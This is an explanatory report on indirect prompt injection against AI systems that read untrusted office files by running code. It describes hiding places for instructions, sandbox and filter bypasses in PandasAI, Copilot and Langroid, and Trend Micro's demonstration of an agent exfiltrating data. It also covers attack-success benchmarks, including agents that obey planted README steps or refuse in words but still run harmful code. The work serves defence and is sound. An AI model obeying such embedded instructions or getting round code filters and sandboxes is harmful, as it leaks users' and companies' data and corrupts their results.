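# Sandbox escape and data theft in AI systems that process untrusted documents by running code

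## What happens when an AI system reads a file by writing and running code?

Many AI assistants handle an uploaded file by writing and running code. If a user asks for the total of a spreadsheet, the assistant's language model writes a short program. A tool called a code interpreter runs the program and returns the output to the model, which then writes an answer. ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot all have code interpreters, and companies also build them into automated processes that nobody watches. The security problem is that a stranger who supplied the file may be able to influence what the code does, because the model writes the code with the file's text in its input.

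For that reason the code normally runs in a sandbox, an environment meant to confine it to certain files, system functions and network destinations. The host is the machine on which the sandbox runs, together with its operating system. Sandboxes are much older than language models. One definition in *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, comes from a March 2000 bulletin and gives the example of a Java applet, a small program that web pages used to run in the browser.

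Models get a code interpreter mainly because they are unreliable at mechanical calculation. Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II* describes code execution as a way to make up for the weak arithmetic that results from predicting the most likely next piece of text, and Rubrik Zero Labs' *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (2026) gives the same reason. Models have since become strong at mathematics, but a program that adds up four thousand invoice lines gives the same total every time, and an accountant can check how it got there. Code can also produce files that a text reply cannot contain. Anthropic's *Claude can now create and edit files* (2025) announced a feature that lets users upload data and get back finished spreadsheets, slides and documents.

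### An invoice pipeline, stage by stage

A company might receive its suppliers' invoices as Word and Excel files. Its pipeline, the software that moves each file from one step to the next, prompts a model to total the invoices, chart the totals and produce a report for the finance department. Every month, the model receives the same request from the company along with files from outsiders.

At upload, the pipeline copies the files to where the code will run. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Code Interpreter*, its tool automatically puts every file in the model's input into the sandbox, and the accepted formats include Word, Excel and CSV (plain-text tables). The supplier controls everything in the copied file, including comments, document properties and white text on a white page as well as the visible amounts.

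Next, a parser, a program that understands a file format, opens each file and extracts the text. The company chooses the parser, but the supplier wrote the files, and extraction loses much that a human reader would use. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of instructions hidden in PDF files, describes the result as a flattened prompt, which keeps the words but not the layout and font details that would reveal a hidden line. Some systems can skip this stage and let the model open the file with its own code. Claude can do this with large PDFs, according to Anthropic's help page *Create and edit files with Claude*, and the model then sees any text later, as program output.

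The model now reads the company's request and the suppliers' words as one continuous text. Developers may mark where one ends and the other begins, but the model itself does not enforce that boundary, as David C points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It treats all of the text the same way, using it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word).

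The model then writes code, usually in Python, that depends on all of that material. Normally the program opens the workbooks, adds up a column and draws a bar chart. In an automated pipeline, no employee reads the program before the code interpreter runs it in the sandbox. The code doesn't record which sentence prompted which line. The company decides what the sandbox permits, but its request and the suppliers' text both influence the code, and nobody can say in advance how much influence each will have.

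The output, whether a table of totals or an error message, then returns to the model. *CIBER*, a security benchmark for code interpreters (Ba, Li and Li, 2026), describes this cycle as a loop of thinking, coding, executing and observing. The loop may repeat many times. OpenAI's documentation, for example, describes a model that keeps rewriting failed code until it runs. Each round can bring the supplier's words back to the model, because a program that prints the cells of an invoice returns their contents as a new result. A system that screened the text at extraction but not when output returns to the model would miss these words.

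Finally, the report, the workbook and the chart leave the sandbox as files, and the pipeline sends them to the finance department. Staff there receive them as the company's own documents, even though a supplier's text was present at almost every step while they were being made.

### How ordinary text becomes code

In indirect prompt injection, a model reads a file or other material that contains instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and argued that for a model, processing untrusted text is analogous to executing arbitrary code, in the sense that the text could steer the model and whatever tools it had. In the invoice pipeline, the analogy becomes literal. A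 spreadsheet comment contains an instruction to do an extra step before the totals, the model treats it as part of the job and writes Python for that step, and the interpreter runs the code.

Older defences against hostile office files don't stop instructions injected into a document. A macro is a program stored inside a Word or Excel file. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* says that attackers commonly use macros to deploy malware and ransomware, which is why Office now refuses to run them in files from the internet. This works because the code is already in the file, where Office can recognise it. An invoice with an injected instruction contains no program. A company can block every macro it receives and still run the attacker's code, because the model writes that code only after reading the file.

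Parser bugs are the other old danger. Malformed data exploits a mistake in the program that reads the file, which can happen without a model. OSV's *CVE-2025-64712* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a bug in "unstructured", a library that many AI systems use to take in documents. A crafted Outlook message could make the library write files outside the intended folder. Attias (2026), in *DESTRUCTURED*, reports that this could let an attacker run code on the machine that parsed the message. Version 0.18.18 of the library fixed the flaw. NVD's *CVE-2025-66516 Detail* describes a similar flaw in the text extractor Apache Tika, where a form embedded in a PDF could make the parser load resources chosen by the attacker. It affects Tika's core module up to version 3.2.1 and is fixed in version 3.2.2.

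Parser bugs still matter to the invoice company. If it extracts file contents on its own server before using a sandbox, an attacker who exploits a parser bug gains direct control of that server. Designers can avoid this by putting the parser inside the sandbox too, as Microsoft did with Copilot. *How we Rooted Copilot* (Bernard, 2025) found a Tika server running next to the Python environment there.

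A patch can fix a parser bug, but indirect prompt injection works even without such a bug. The parser extracts the text correctly, the model follows an instruction in that text, and the interpreter runs valid code. David C compares this to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers fixed that problem by sending commands and data to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent separation, and David C thinks they may never have one.

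### Unwanted code, stolen data and escape

Security write-ups use the label "remote code execution" for events that differ greatly in severity. One such event is unwanted code running inside the sandbox. A sandbox escape means that code inside the sandbox gains access to the host, or to anything else the sandbox was meant to keep from it. Exfiltration means sending data to someone who is not entitled to it, with or without an escape. Academic research offers little evidence of how often each occurs. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 3.5%, or three papers, dealt with the security of code execution. Most of the evidence comes from companies that attack or sell these products.

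In 2024, OpenAI excluded reports that showed only code running inside the sandbox from its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding security holes, because running code there "is an intended product feature". Anyone who believed their code had run outside the sandbox had to include system details that would show whether it had.

An attacker who runs code with administrator rights inside a sandbox may still be unable to steal data or escape. Bernard obtained such rights in Copilot's sandbox by typing requests as an ordinary user. The boundary between the ordinary and administrator accounts failed because a process with full rights trusted a folder that ordinary code could change. Bernard described the benefit as "Absolutely nothing!" The sandbox held no interesting files, its outgoing traffic was off, and Bernard found no way out to the host. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by July 2025.

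That result depends on the sandbox being empty. Park describes a background program in ChatGPT's sandbox that could wait for more documents in the same session and replace their links with malicious ones. This was possible because the sandbox let the program keep running with write access to the user's files. Park reports a December 2024 fix for a separate crash involving crafted spreadsheets, but doesn't report a fix for this weakness. An invoice pipeline that opened every supplier's file in one sandbox would have the same weakness, since one invoice could change the figures in another without any data leaving the machine.

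Exfiltration requires access to valuable data and a way to send it out. Anthropic warns users that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude read sensitive data from a connected source and leak it through the sandbox's network access. This requires no sandbox escape, because the code uses a connection that the settings allow. Anthropic says that switching off network access eliminates the risk "entirely", but adds in a note that connections through MCP, a standard for linking models to outside tools and data, stay open regardless of the setting. The assurance therefore covers only the sandbox's own traffic.

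An agent can leak data without running any code. Microsoft (2026) describes a finance agent that automatically processes every message sent to a company's invoice mailbox. An outsider sends an email that looks like an invoice but also tells the agent to search the company's internal documents and email the results back. The agent needs only its search and email tools to do this. It is supposed to handle only invoices and routine finance questions, but that limit is an instruction to the model, which another instruction can override. Microsoft presents the scenario as realistic and uses it to show its monitoring product blocking the search, so it is evidence that such a theft is plausible, not that one has happened. Since March 2026, OpenAI has accepted reports of attacker text that hijacks a user's agent and leaks data, even where the behaviour would not count as a conventional security flaw.

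A sandbox escape is also distinct from data theft. Code that reaches the host has escaped even if it takes nothing, and the company then has to worry about everything else on that machine. In ChatMate, an attack that Rubrik Zero Labs published in July 2026, a malicious document led to code execution and then to an escape from Copilot's sandbox.

Some systems run generated code without a sandbox. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes a test of an internal analytics tool that used PandasAI, a library that turns questions about data into Python. The code ran in the application's own environment. The only barrier was a filter for dangerous operations, which NVIDIA's testers bypassed using functions that the permitted libraries had imported. After several rounds of fixes, the maintainers offered a sandbox as an optional extension, along with a model-based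 safety check that NVIDIA still considers possible to bypass. If a company ran the library without the extension, anyone who got unwanted code to run would control the application's environment.

### What the attacker has to work with

The attacker in the invoice example, a supplier or someone posing as one, controls only a single file. The attacker has no account on the company's system and cannot type anything to the model, and the report goes to a finance department whose mail the attacker does not read. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes the indirect attacker as an outsider without inside knowledge who only has to place content where the agent will read it. In a more intrusive invoice scenario from Microsoft (2026), the attacker tampers with the description of a tool connected to the agent, which someone who only sends an invoice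 cannot do.

An attacker who cannot see the system must put everything the attack needs in the file from the start, or rely on the code being able to fetch it. Stealing data also requires a way to send it to the attacker, but falsifying a total or wrecking a report does not. Published tests often assume a stronger attacker. In CIBER, the attacker knows which tools the system has, watches its replies and refines the attack. The benchmark's version of indirect injection also replaces the model's code or the interpreter's output, whereas an invoice could only try to get the model to write such code. CIBER therefore measures what happens once hostile material is already in the exchange between model and interpreter, and its success rates do not carry over directly to a file sent by an outsider.

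However, an attacker can practise, because the models and interpreters are commercial products. Anyone can subscribe to one and test invoices on it until something works. OpenAI asks that a reported hijack succeed at least half the time, which is sensible for a bounty scheme, but a fraudster who sends two hundred invoices would settle for a much lower success rate.

The pipeline also lacks a user watching it, a safeguard that chat assistants rely on. Anthropic recommends that users watch Claude while it works and stop it if it accesses data unexpectedly. Microsoft's mailbox agent starts when an email arrives, and the invoice pipeline can start the same way at night, when nobody is there to stop it.

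## How can text in an office file cause code to run?

A sentence in a supplier's invoice can end up as running code only if the model reads it and it influences the program the model writes. Someone who opened the invoice first might find nothing odd, because Office programs display only part of what a file contains.

### Where a file can hold text that nobody notices

A modern Word, Excel or PowerPoint file is a ZIP archive of smaller files. One holds the main text, and others hold comments, headers, formatting and properties. Office assembles these into the page on the screen and leaves out whatever the file marks as hidden. Formatting can also make text invisible. *PhantomLint* (2025), which describes a detector for hidden prompts, says the most common method is to give the text the same colour as the background. It also lists placing text under an image or beyond the edge of the page,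 and making it fully transparent. Prompts can also be hidden in comments, annotations and metadata such as the document's title and author, according to *Countermind* (2025), a proposed security design for language models.

| File | Where an instruction can sit | Why a reader may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Word | White text, text formatted as hidden, a text box off the page or behind a picture, a picture's written description, document properties | The normal page view doesn't show it |
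| Excel | Hidden rows, columns and sheets, cell comments, cells far from the data | Excel shows it only if the reader unhides it, opens it or scrolls to it |
| CSV | A very long cell, or a cell thousands of rows down | It is visible, but few people read that far |
| Image | Lettering almost the same colour as the background | The contrast is too low for the eye |

In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) planted marker text throughout Office files and ran ten widely used extractors on them. In 19 kinds of location (ten in PowerPoint, five in Excel and four in Word), at least one extractor returned text that Office's default view does not show. CSV files have few such locations, because they have no formatting and a viewer shows the characters as stored.

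Hidden content is also common in legitimate files. Li found text formatted as hidden in 7% of 1,000 real Word documents, hidden sheets in 6% of 917 spreadsheets, and speaker notes in 71% of 312 presentations. A company that rejected every such file would also reject files from ordinary suppliers.

Hiding an instruction helps the attacker only if somebody looks at the file, such as an employee who checks it before uploading it or goes back to it after something has gone wrong. In the unattended invoice pipeline, a supplier could put the instruction in plain black text under the payment terms.

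### How extraction removes the disguise

Extraction usually drops formatting, so the model receives hidden text in the same form as visible text, such as an invoice number. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 extraction tools on 21 ways to make the extracted content differ from what Office displays. All nine tools that handle Word files returned text formatted as hidden, and all eight that handle Excel files returned the contents of hidden columns.

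Tools that try to extract everything in a document return the most planted text. Microsoft's converter markitdown returned it in 17 of the 21 constructions. The Python library python-docx returned it in only one of the eight constructions that involve Word, partly because it ignores much of the document. Li found that python-docx also drops headers, footers and footnotes, which people can see and which may contain the terms of a contract.

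Changing the model makes little difference at this stage. Liu, Liu and colleagues sent files to three Claude models of different strength through the same extraction software, and the same 16 constructions worked on all three. Updating the extraction software, however, can change what reaches the model. Version 3.8.3 of the converter pandoc missed a text box placed off the page, but version 3.10 returned it, so a routine update could give attackers a new place to hide text.

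An ordinary text extractor skips text inside a picture, so that text reaches the model only if the system passes the image along or runs character recognition on it. Sean Park of the security company Trend Micro demonstrated an image that looks blank to a person but contains text that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could read. Park warns in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III* that a model may act on such text as soon as a user uploads the image. So converting every page to an image would remove text formatted as hidden, but it could leave faint lettering in place.

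A more faithful extractor can close much of the gap between what a person sees in a file and what the model receives. Li built one called Prism, which uses the file's display rules to work out what a person would see and passes only that to the model. It removed the hidden claims in all of Li's test attacks. It would not remove instructions that are visible to the reader, which Li deliberately excluded from the study.

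### Why labelling the text is not enough

Developers mark each stretch of text as, for example, the user's request or tool output, and they train models to give tool output no authority. A spreadsheet comment that the interpreter prints carries the tool-output marker, so in principle the model should use it only as information.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, investigated why this fails. They put identical passages of web text inside different markers and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activity, which marker surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then took reasoning that a model had written during a conversation about gardening and marked it as coming from the user. In gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, the style of the text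 outweighed this label. The classifier gave an average probability of 85% that the passage was the model's own reasoning and 2% that it was the user's.

That measurement alone does not prove that style causes models to obey, so Ye and colleagues also inserted forged reasoning in favour of forbidden requests, then had another model rewrite the same argument in a different style. The rewriting cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 10%. The newest models in these attack tests were from the GPT-5 family, so the effect may be smaller in the models of late 2026. Still, the result suggests that a comment in an invoice may be more likely to work if it reads like a colleague's request than if it orders the model to ignore its instructions. A comment that reads like a colleague's request is also harder for a person to recognise as an attack.

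### Two routes from text to code

The most direct way is for the text to ask for code, as in the earlier example of a spreadsheet comment that adds a step to the job. The file can also include the finished program, so that the model only has to pass it to the interpreter. Greshake and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the instruction could also be encoded in a Python program that the model is told to run. The encoded text could then pass a screening step and become readable only when the program outputs it.

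A supplier's text can also change the code that the model writes for the analysis that the company requested. To total an invoice, the model has to decide which column to add, which rows to skip and what units the amounts are in, and the text can influence each decision. For example, a note that the figures are in thousands may lead the model to multiply them by a thousand. The resulting program reads a column, multiplies and adds, so a filter for dangerous code would not flag it.

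Someone who supplies a file can sometimes mislead an AI system without writing any instructions. In one of Li's spreadsheets, a cell stores 1,000,000, but its number format makes Excel display $1,000. Six of seven spreadsheet extractors returned 1,000,000. When Li gave the file to four chat assistants and four coding agents in October 2026, it misled seven of the eight in at least nine of ten trials each. In a separate test on the extracted text, Claude Opus 5.5 checked the total against the individual amounts, but extraction had inflated those too, so the total seemed right.

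A model that writes its own code to open a file can avoid such errors by inspecting the file closely. Across all five of Li's attacks, Claude Code and Google's Antigravity unpacked the archive and inspected its parts, and were wrong in fewer than a quarter of trials. Copilot CLI and Codex relied on standard extraction and were wrong in more than 80%. These attacks change the result of an ordinary program but don't give whoever supplied the file control over what the program does.

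An altered analysis can still give an attacker control of the host if the software treats a calculation as a program. Langroid, a framework for building applications on language models, had a feature that let the model fill in a field with a calculation to perform on a table. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attacker could get the model to put a hostile expression there. Langroid passed the expression to an evaluation function in pandas, a Python library for data tables, and it could then run commands and take over the host. The field was meant to contain only a calculation, but the function that evaluated it could do much more. Langroid has since released a fixed version.

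### Trend Micro's Word documents

In 2025 Trend Micro tested the direct route on two systems, including ChatGPT's data analysis feature, which had a code interpreter. Park uploaded a Word document with hidden instructions, and ChatGPT ran code that extracted the document's contents. The model failed to separate the user's request from the file and treated text from the document as part of its task. Park had switched on code execution in the settings and describes it as off by default. Park reports no fix.

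Park lists three kinds of data at risk besides the uploaded document: the conversation, other uploaded files and the memory that ChatGPT keeps about a user. Any of these might contain passwords, health records or business plans. A program in the sandbox cannot open the conversation directly, but the model has it as input and could copy parts of it into the code.

Getting the data out is harder. Park's earlier report on the same sandbox describes its internet access as blocked. The later report raises the possibility that attackers could get around ChatGPT's restrictions on web addresses by using well-known or compromised sites. The ChatGPT test is therefore stronger evidence that a document can trigger code than that the document's author could have collected any data.

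Trend Micro completed the theft on Pandora, an agent it had built for such experiments. Pandora ran on GPT-4o and could execute any code inside a container with unrestricted internet access. The document was disguised as an actor's CV and contained a Python program. Pandora extracted the text on upload and added it to the model's input. When the user sent a query, the model ran the program in its Python tool, which sent sensitive data to a server standing in for the attacker's. Pandora then replied that the task was complete, a message also specified in the injected code.

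Trend Micro had set up the container in this test to permit outgoing connections, and the program used one, so the test showed neither a container failure nor a product flaw to fix. The test also helped the attacker, because Park says that a "crafted user query" activated the program. Someone sending an invoice can't control what the company asks the AI system, so they would need a document that works with the company's usual request. The next section covers measurements of how often current models would follow the instructions in such a document.

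### Can a filter replace the sandbox?

If a file can influence the code, an obvious defence is to inspect the code before running it. PandasAI, the library in the analytics tool that NVIDIA's security testers attacked, relied on a filter to do this. The testers typed their text into the tool as users, so they had more control than a supplier would. They had to get past a check on the question's topic, make the model return code of their choosing, and get that code past the filter. The code could then run commands on the machine.

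NVIDIA concludes that filtering code can supplement a sandbox but never replace one. It reasons that a model that reads untrusted text produces untrusted code, whoever operates the model. A filter examines that code before it runs, but a Python program can assemble the name of a forbidden function while running, or reach the function through a library that the filter permits. Attackers can keep trying new combinations. A sandbox limits what the program can reach whatever the code looks like, so its developers don't have to predict those combinations.

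The history of the flaw, CVE-2024-12366, fits this reasoning. An outside researcher reported the problem publicly in April 2023. NVIDIA reported further issues in June 2024, and the maintainers released fixes in July. On 20 November the maintainers confirmed that the fixes dealt with the original demonstration, but five days later NVIDIA sent them an updated demonstration that got past the fixes. The flaw received its CVE number in February 2025. The optional sandbox was the remedy that changed the design.

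Still, this filter had a weakness that others could avoid. It ran inside the same Python program as the code it was meant to restrict, and in one of NVIDIA's demonstrations the generated code added an entry to the filter's list of permitted names. A separate checker would not have that problem. A company could also give up general-purpose code and let the model choose from a few fixed operations, such as adding a column or drawing a chart. NVIDIA's argument is weak against that design, because a short list of operations leaves no room for disguised code. But the Langroid flaw shows that a field meant for calculations can run other code if the software that evaluates it allows it, and an interpreter limited to six operations would lose most of its value.

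NVIDIA also calls sandboxing the "only reliable boundary", which is too strong if the aim is to protect data, because data was still sent out of Pandora despite its sandbox. NVIDIA's more careful claim is that isolation limits the damage to one session or user, but in the invoice pipeline one session may contain every supplier's prices and bank details. Park concludes from the ChatGPT tests that running Python in an isolated environment is not enough on its own. The two positions are compatible because NVIDIA mainly wants to protect the application's server, while Park wants to protect the user's files.

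### What has changed since 2023

Greshake and colleagues described most of the elements of this attack in February 2023. They showed that text invisible to the user on a web page could steer the chatbot in Microsoft's Edge browser, and they built an example of a prompt hidden in an image. Later that year, Liu, Deng and colleagues studied the frameworks that developers use to connect models to other software in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*. RCE stands for remote code execution, which here means getting an application's server to run an attacker's code.

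Their tool traced paths through a framework's source code from the functions that application developers call to those that execute code. In 11 frameworks, it found 20 flaws, 19 of which allowed remote code execution. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17. The researchers then tried prompts on 51 applications that might be affected. The prompts worked against 17 and executed code in 16 of those. As in the PandasAI case, the attacker was a user typing a request, and the frameworks ran what the model returned, often without any check or isolation.

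At the time, Liu, Deng and colleagues doubted that sandboxes were practical. They thought conventional ones were too bulky for lightweight applications and feared that strict limits would break the frameworks' features. The large assistants have since adopted sandboxes. Attackers can also now deliver their text in a file without using the application themselves.

Frameworks still have these flaws. Ma and colleagues examined 2,888 reported vulnerabilities in open-source AI components and found 41 that an attacker could exploit only through the action of a language model. Just over half of these had the highest severity rating, and 20 involved running generated code or expressions. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) analysed 295 GitHub security advisories for software connected with language models. Code injection was the most frequent weakness, with 24 cases, and the study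 found no type of programming error specific to language models.

Such flaws are awkward to fix because customers often want the product to run generated code. Ma and colleagues tested AI repair agents on their collection of flaws, using models such as GPT-5.2-Codex, which newer models have since overtaken. On average, 72.3% of the agents' patches passed either the security tests or the functionality tests, but not both.

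## How often do models follow instructions hidden in files, and can filters stop them?

In 2026 tests, the newest models obeyed planted instructions between almost never and one time in ten. The rate varied with the tester, the attacks and the model's task. Developers publish their results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and outside companies run separate tests. Few tests combine an office file with a code interpreter, so the results are only a rough guide to what would happen in the invoice pipeline.

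### What the developers report

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect prompt injections, so about 2.9% succeeded (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The model resisted 99.99% of direct injections, in which the user types the attack. In August, 3.77% of indirect attacks and 0.05% of direct attacks had succeeded against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The direct attacks in August came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI had trained to attack other models. TechRepublic lists uploaded files among the ways an indirect attack can arrive. It also stresses that the percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in a working product.

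Such averages can hide a weak spot. According to the security company NeuralTrust, GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect robustness score in June on connectors, which link a model to services such as email, but scored 0.910 on function calls. In a function call, the model asks a program to carry out an operation, and models usually run code in an interpreter this way. The 9% of attacks that got through on function calls are therefore the greater concern for the company with the invoice pipeline. The perfect score on connectors may partly reflect an easy test. VentureBeat pointed out that for the earlier GPT-5.5, OpenAI had tested connectors only with attacks it already knew.

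In a test of Anthropic's models by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. Anthropic describes a later model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust to date on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection.

For agents that write code, Digital Applied (2026) cites an attack success rate of 0.41% from the system card of Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The attacks were adaptive (the attacker could change them in response to the model's behaviour), and each scenario allowed 200 attempts. A coding agent is more like a code interpreter than a browser agent is, but it usually works on a programmer's own project rather than strangers' files.

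An attack's success rate can vary widely between settings, even with the same model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt at the same attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. Both figures are for the model without extra safeguards. A company therefore can't assume that its own pipeline will match the rate in a system card.

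### What outsiders find

Gray Swan also ran a public contest, described in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* (Dziemian, 2026), in which 464 people attacked agents built on 13 models. Some of the agents wrote code. Participants made more than 272,000 attempts and averaged nearly 600 each, so they could learn from their failures. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

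The contestants also had to keep the user from noticing the hijack. Attacking an unattended pipeline with a hostile invoice is easier in this respect because there is no user to deceive. But the sender can't see how the agent reacts, and so can't correct a failed attempt as a contestant could.

The models in that contest are now old. *FrontierBreach*, by the security vendor PromptArmor, covers newer ones. It took professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and added attacks modelled on those PromptArmor's researchers had found in real products. The attackers' aims included stealing data and holding it to ransom. Attacks succeeded in 2.4% of cases against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2. The margins of error for the last two are about four percentage points either way, so the difference between them could be chance. The average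 success rate across the original 21 models was 34.9%, and the rate against Grok 4.5 was 91.4%.

PromptArmor measured a rate of 33.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly nine times the average OpenAI had reported in August for indirect attacks. PromptArmor argues that older benchmarks use outdated attacks that no longer work on leading models. It sells protection against indirect attacks, so it has a commercial interest in finding ones that work. But an attacker would look for those too, and the gap suggests that the company with the invoice pipeline should not treat a developer's average as the worst case.

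### What happens when the agent can run code

CIBER, the benchmark from February 2026, tests code interpreters directly. Ba and colleagues ran 57,000 test cases with six models and two open-source interpreters, covering 25 scenarios such as listing sensitive files. A model may refuse in its reply but still run the harmful code, so they also inspected the container for changed files and unexpected processes. On plain-language inputs, indirect injection succeeded in 71.8% of cases on average and direct injection in 59.4%.

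These rates are weak evidence about the latest assistants. The newest model in the benchmark, GPT-5-mini, had the lowest rate, with indirect injection succeeding in 58.3% of cases. More importantly, CIBER's indirect attack doesn't hide text in a document. In OpenCodeInterpreter, the test replaced the model's code with hostile code just before execution, so the model had no opportunity to refuse. In OpenInterpreter, the test planted the attack in the output of earlier code, and the model then had to write the hostile program itself.

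This difference explains nearly all of indirect injection's apparent advantage. On OpenInterpreter, where the model could still refuse, indirect attacks succeeded in 65.5% of cases and direct ones in 64.7%. On OpenCodeInterpreter, where the attacker could replace the code, the rates were 76.5% and 55.5%.

In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker in a position closer to the supplier's, who could edit or publish text files but could not control or observe the agent that read them. They built their tests from 500 real README files, which explain how to install and use software, and planted instructions to send the attacker a file of personal data. Some versions gave a plain order, while others presented the step as a security suggestion, a request from a teammate or company policy.

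Instructions planted in README files led one commercially deployed agent to leak data in up to 85% of cases. Results were consistent across five programming languages and three positions in the file. The agent could use a terminal, read local files and connect to the internet, so the attack needed no sandbox escape. The only barrier was the model's judgement, which failed because the planted step looked like part of the installation. Agents also followed links from a README to further documents, so a person who reviewed only the README could miss a harmful instruction. Kao and colleagues report no fix and call the threat "currently unmitigated".

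Hidden instructions would probably work less often in an invoice than in a README. An agent that installs software is supposed to follow the steps in the documentation, whereas an agent that totals invoices has little reason to follow instructions in them. The 85% is also the highest rate the researchers observed, not an average. In a sandbox without network access, the agent might have followed the instruction but failed to send the file.

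### Training the model to ignore embedded orders

Developers can train a model to treat a file as information and ignore any instructions in it. Results for Anthropic's browser agents without added safeguards suggest that the models themselves have improved. According to VentureBeat, a single attack succeeded 50.7% of the time against Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview.

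However, training only makes a model less likely to follow instructions hidden in a file, because the model still reads the request and the file as one text. More capable models do not always resist attacks better either. CIBER's direct attacks on OpenInterpreter succeeded slightly more often with GPT-4o (70.3%) than with the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo (67.5%). Ba and colleagues suggest that a model better at following instructions may also be better at following hostile ones. But GPT-5-mini refused more often than either model and had a lower overall attack success rate.

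The model also has no simple rule to learn. People often want an AI system to follow instructions in a file, such as when they ask it to complete a form or install a program. A model that ignored all such instructions would be much less useful. In the invoice pipeline, a request to email the results to an outsider is easy to recognise as improper, but a false note that the amounts are in thousands is harder to spot because it gives no order and an honest supplier might write the same thing.

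### Scanning the file before the model reads it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, in this case harmless and suspicious. It can scan a file's extracted text and reject the file before the main model sees it. Some classifiers use fixed rules, such as lists of suspicious phrases, and others are language models. Kao and colleagues tested 12 rule-based defences and six based on language models. Neither kind detected the planted instructions reliably without also flagging an unacceptable number of harmless files.

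False alarms are a serious problem because most files are harmless. Suppose a company receives 10,000 invoices a month, of which ten are malicious, and its classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Staff would have to examine about 100 harmless invoices to find at most ten attacks. Making the classifier less sensitive would reduce false alarms but let more attacks through. Hidden text doesn't prove that a file is malicious, because legitimate files often contain it too.

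Having employees review the flagged files may not help much. Kao and colleagues found that none of the 15 participants in their study detected the planted instructions. The sample was small, though, and the participants were reading README files, which normally contain instructions. An accountant might be more suspicious of the same text in an invoice.

A classifier that looks for program code can also miss attacks that contain none, because the model can write the code from an innocent-looking description after the scan. CIBER compared attacks written as ready-made code with attacks that described, step by step, what the code should do. The descriptions succeeded in 62.5% of cases and the ready-made code in 48.4%.

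Scanning files only at upload can also miss hidden instructions, because encoded text or text in an image may become readable only in a program's output. To catch these, the pipeline would also have to scan the output of every run, and each extra scan adds another chance of a false alarm.

Safeguards around a model can still reduce the risk considerably. VentureBeat reports that the success rate of attacks on the Opus 4.8 browser agent fell from 31.5% to 0.5% with Anthropic's safeguards. The benefit was smaller for Opus 4.6 in the test with a graphical interface, where attackers could keep trying. By the 200th attempt, at least one attack had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and in 57.1% with them, according to VentureBeat.

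### Checking the code before it runs

A system can also inspect the program that the model writes. Unlike a file scanner, this check doesn't depend on how the attacker worded or hid the instruction. If a program meant to add up invoices tries to open a network connection, the check can reject it. Microsoft 365 Copilot has such a check, which a later section examines as part of the ChatMate attack.

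OpenCodeInterpreter, one of the two interpreters in CIBER, scans each program for forbidden syntax, runs it in a sandbox and cleans the output. Ba and colleagues ran GPT-3.5-Turbo on both interpreters to separate the effect of these protections from that of the model. Direct injection succeeded in 67.5% of cases on OpenInterpreter, which has no such filters, and in 62.0% on OpenCodeInterpreter. The protections helped more against forged conversation histories in which the model appeared to have obeyed similar requests, lowering the success rate from 87.1% to 66.9%.

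Even with the protections, most attacks in both tests succeeded. The 76.5% average success rate for indirect injection on OpenCodeInterpreter is particularly informative about code checks, because the test put hostile code straight into the execution step. The result therefore depended on the interpreter's own defences, not on the model's willingness to obey. The benchmark doesn't show how much the syntax scan contributed compared with the sandbox.

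A scan for forbidden syntax can't reliably identify harmful programs, because harm often depends on a program's purpose. Listing the files in a folder, for example, is a normal first step in analyzing invoices but also a useful one in stealing data. A stricter check could compare the program with the company's request and reject anything the task doesn't need. That would catch many attempts to send data out, but it would probably miss a program that adds up the wrong column.

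### Attackers who adapt and try again

Published defences generally perform much worse against attackers who adapt to them than against the fixed attacks their developers tested. Persistent people can be very effective even without specialised tools. *Current State of AI Agent Security* describes a month-long contest in which attackers made more than two million chat attempts against 50 agents with models from ten laboratories. They got every agent to violate its policies. The attackers talked to the agents directly, so the result doesn't show that a single uploaded file would have succeeded.

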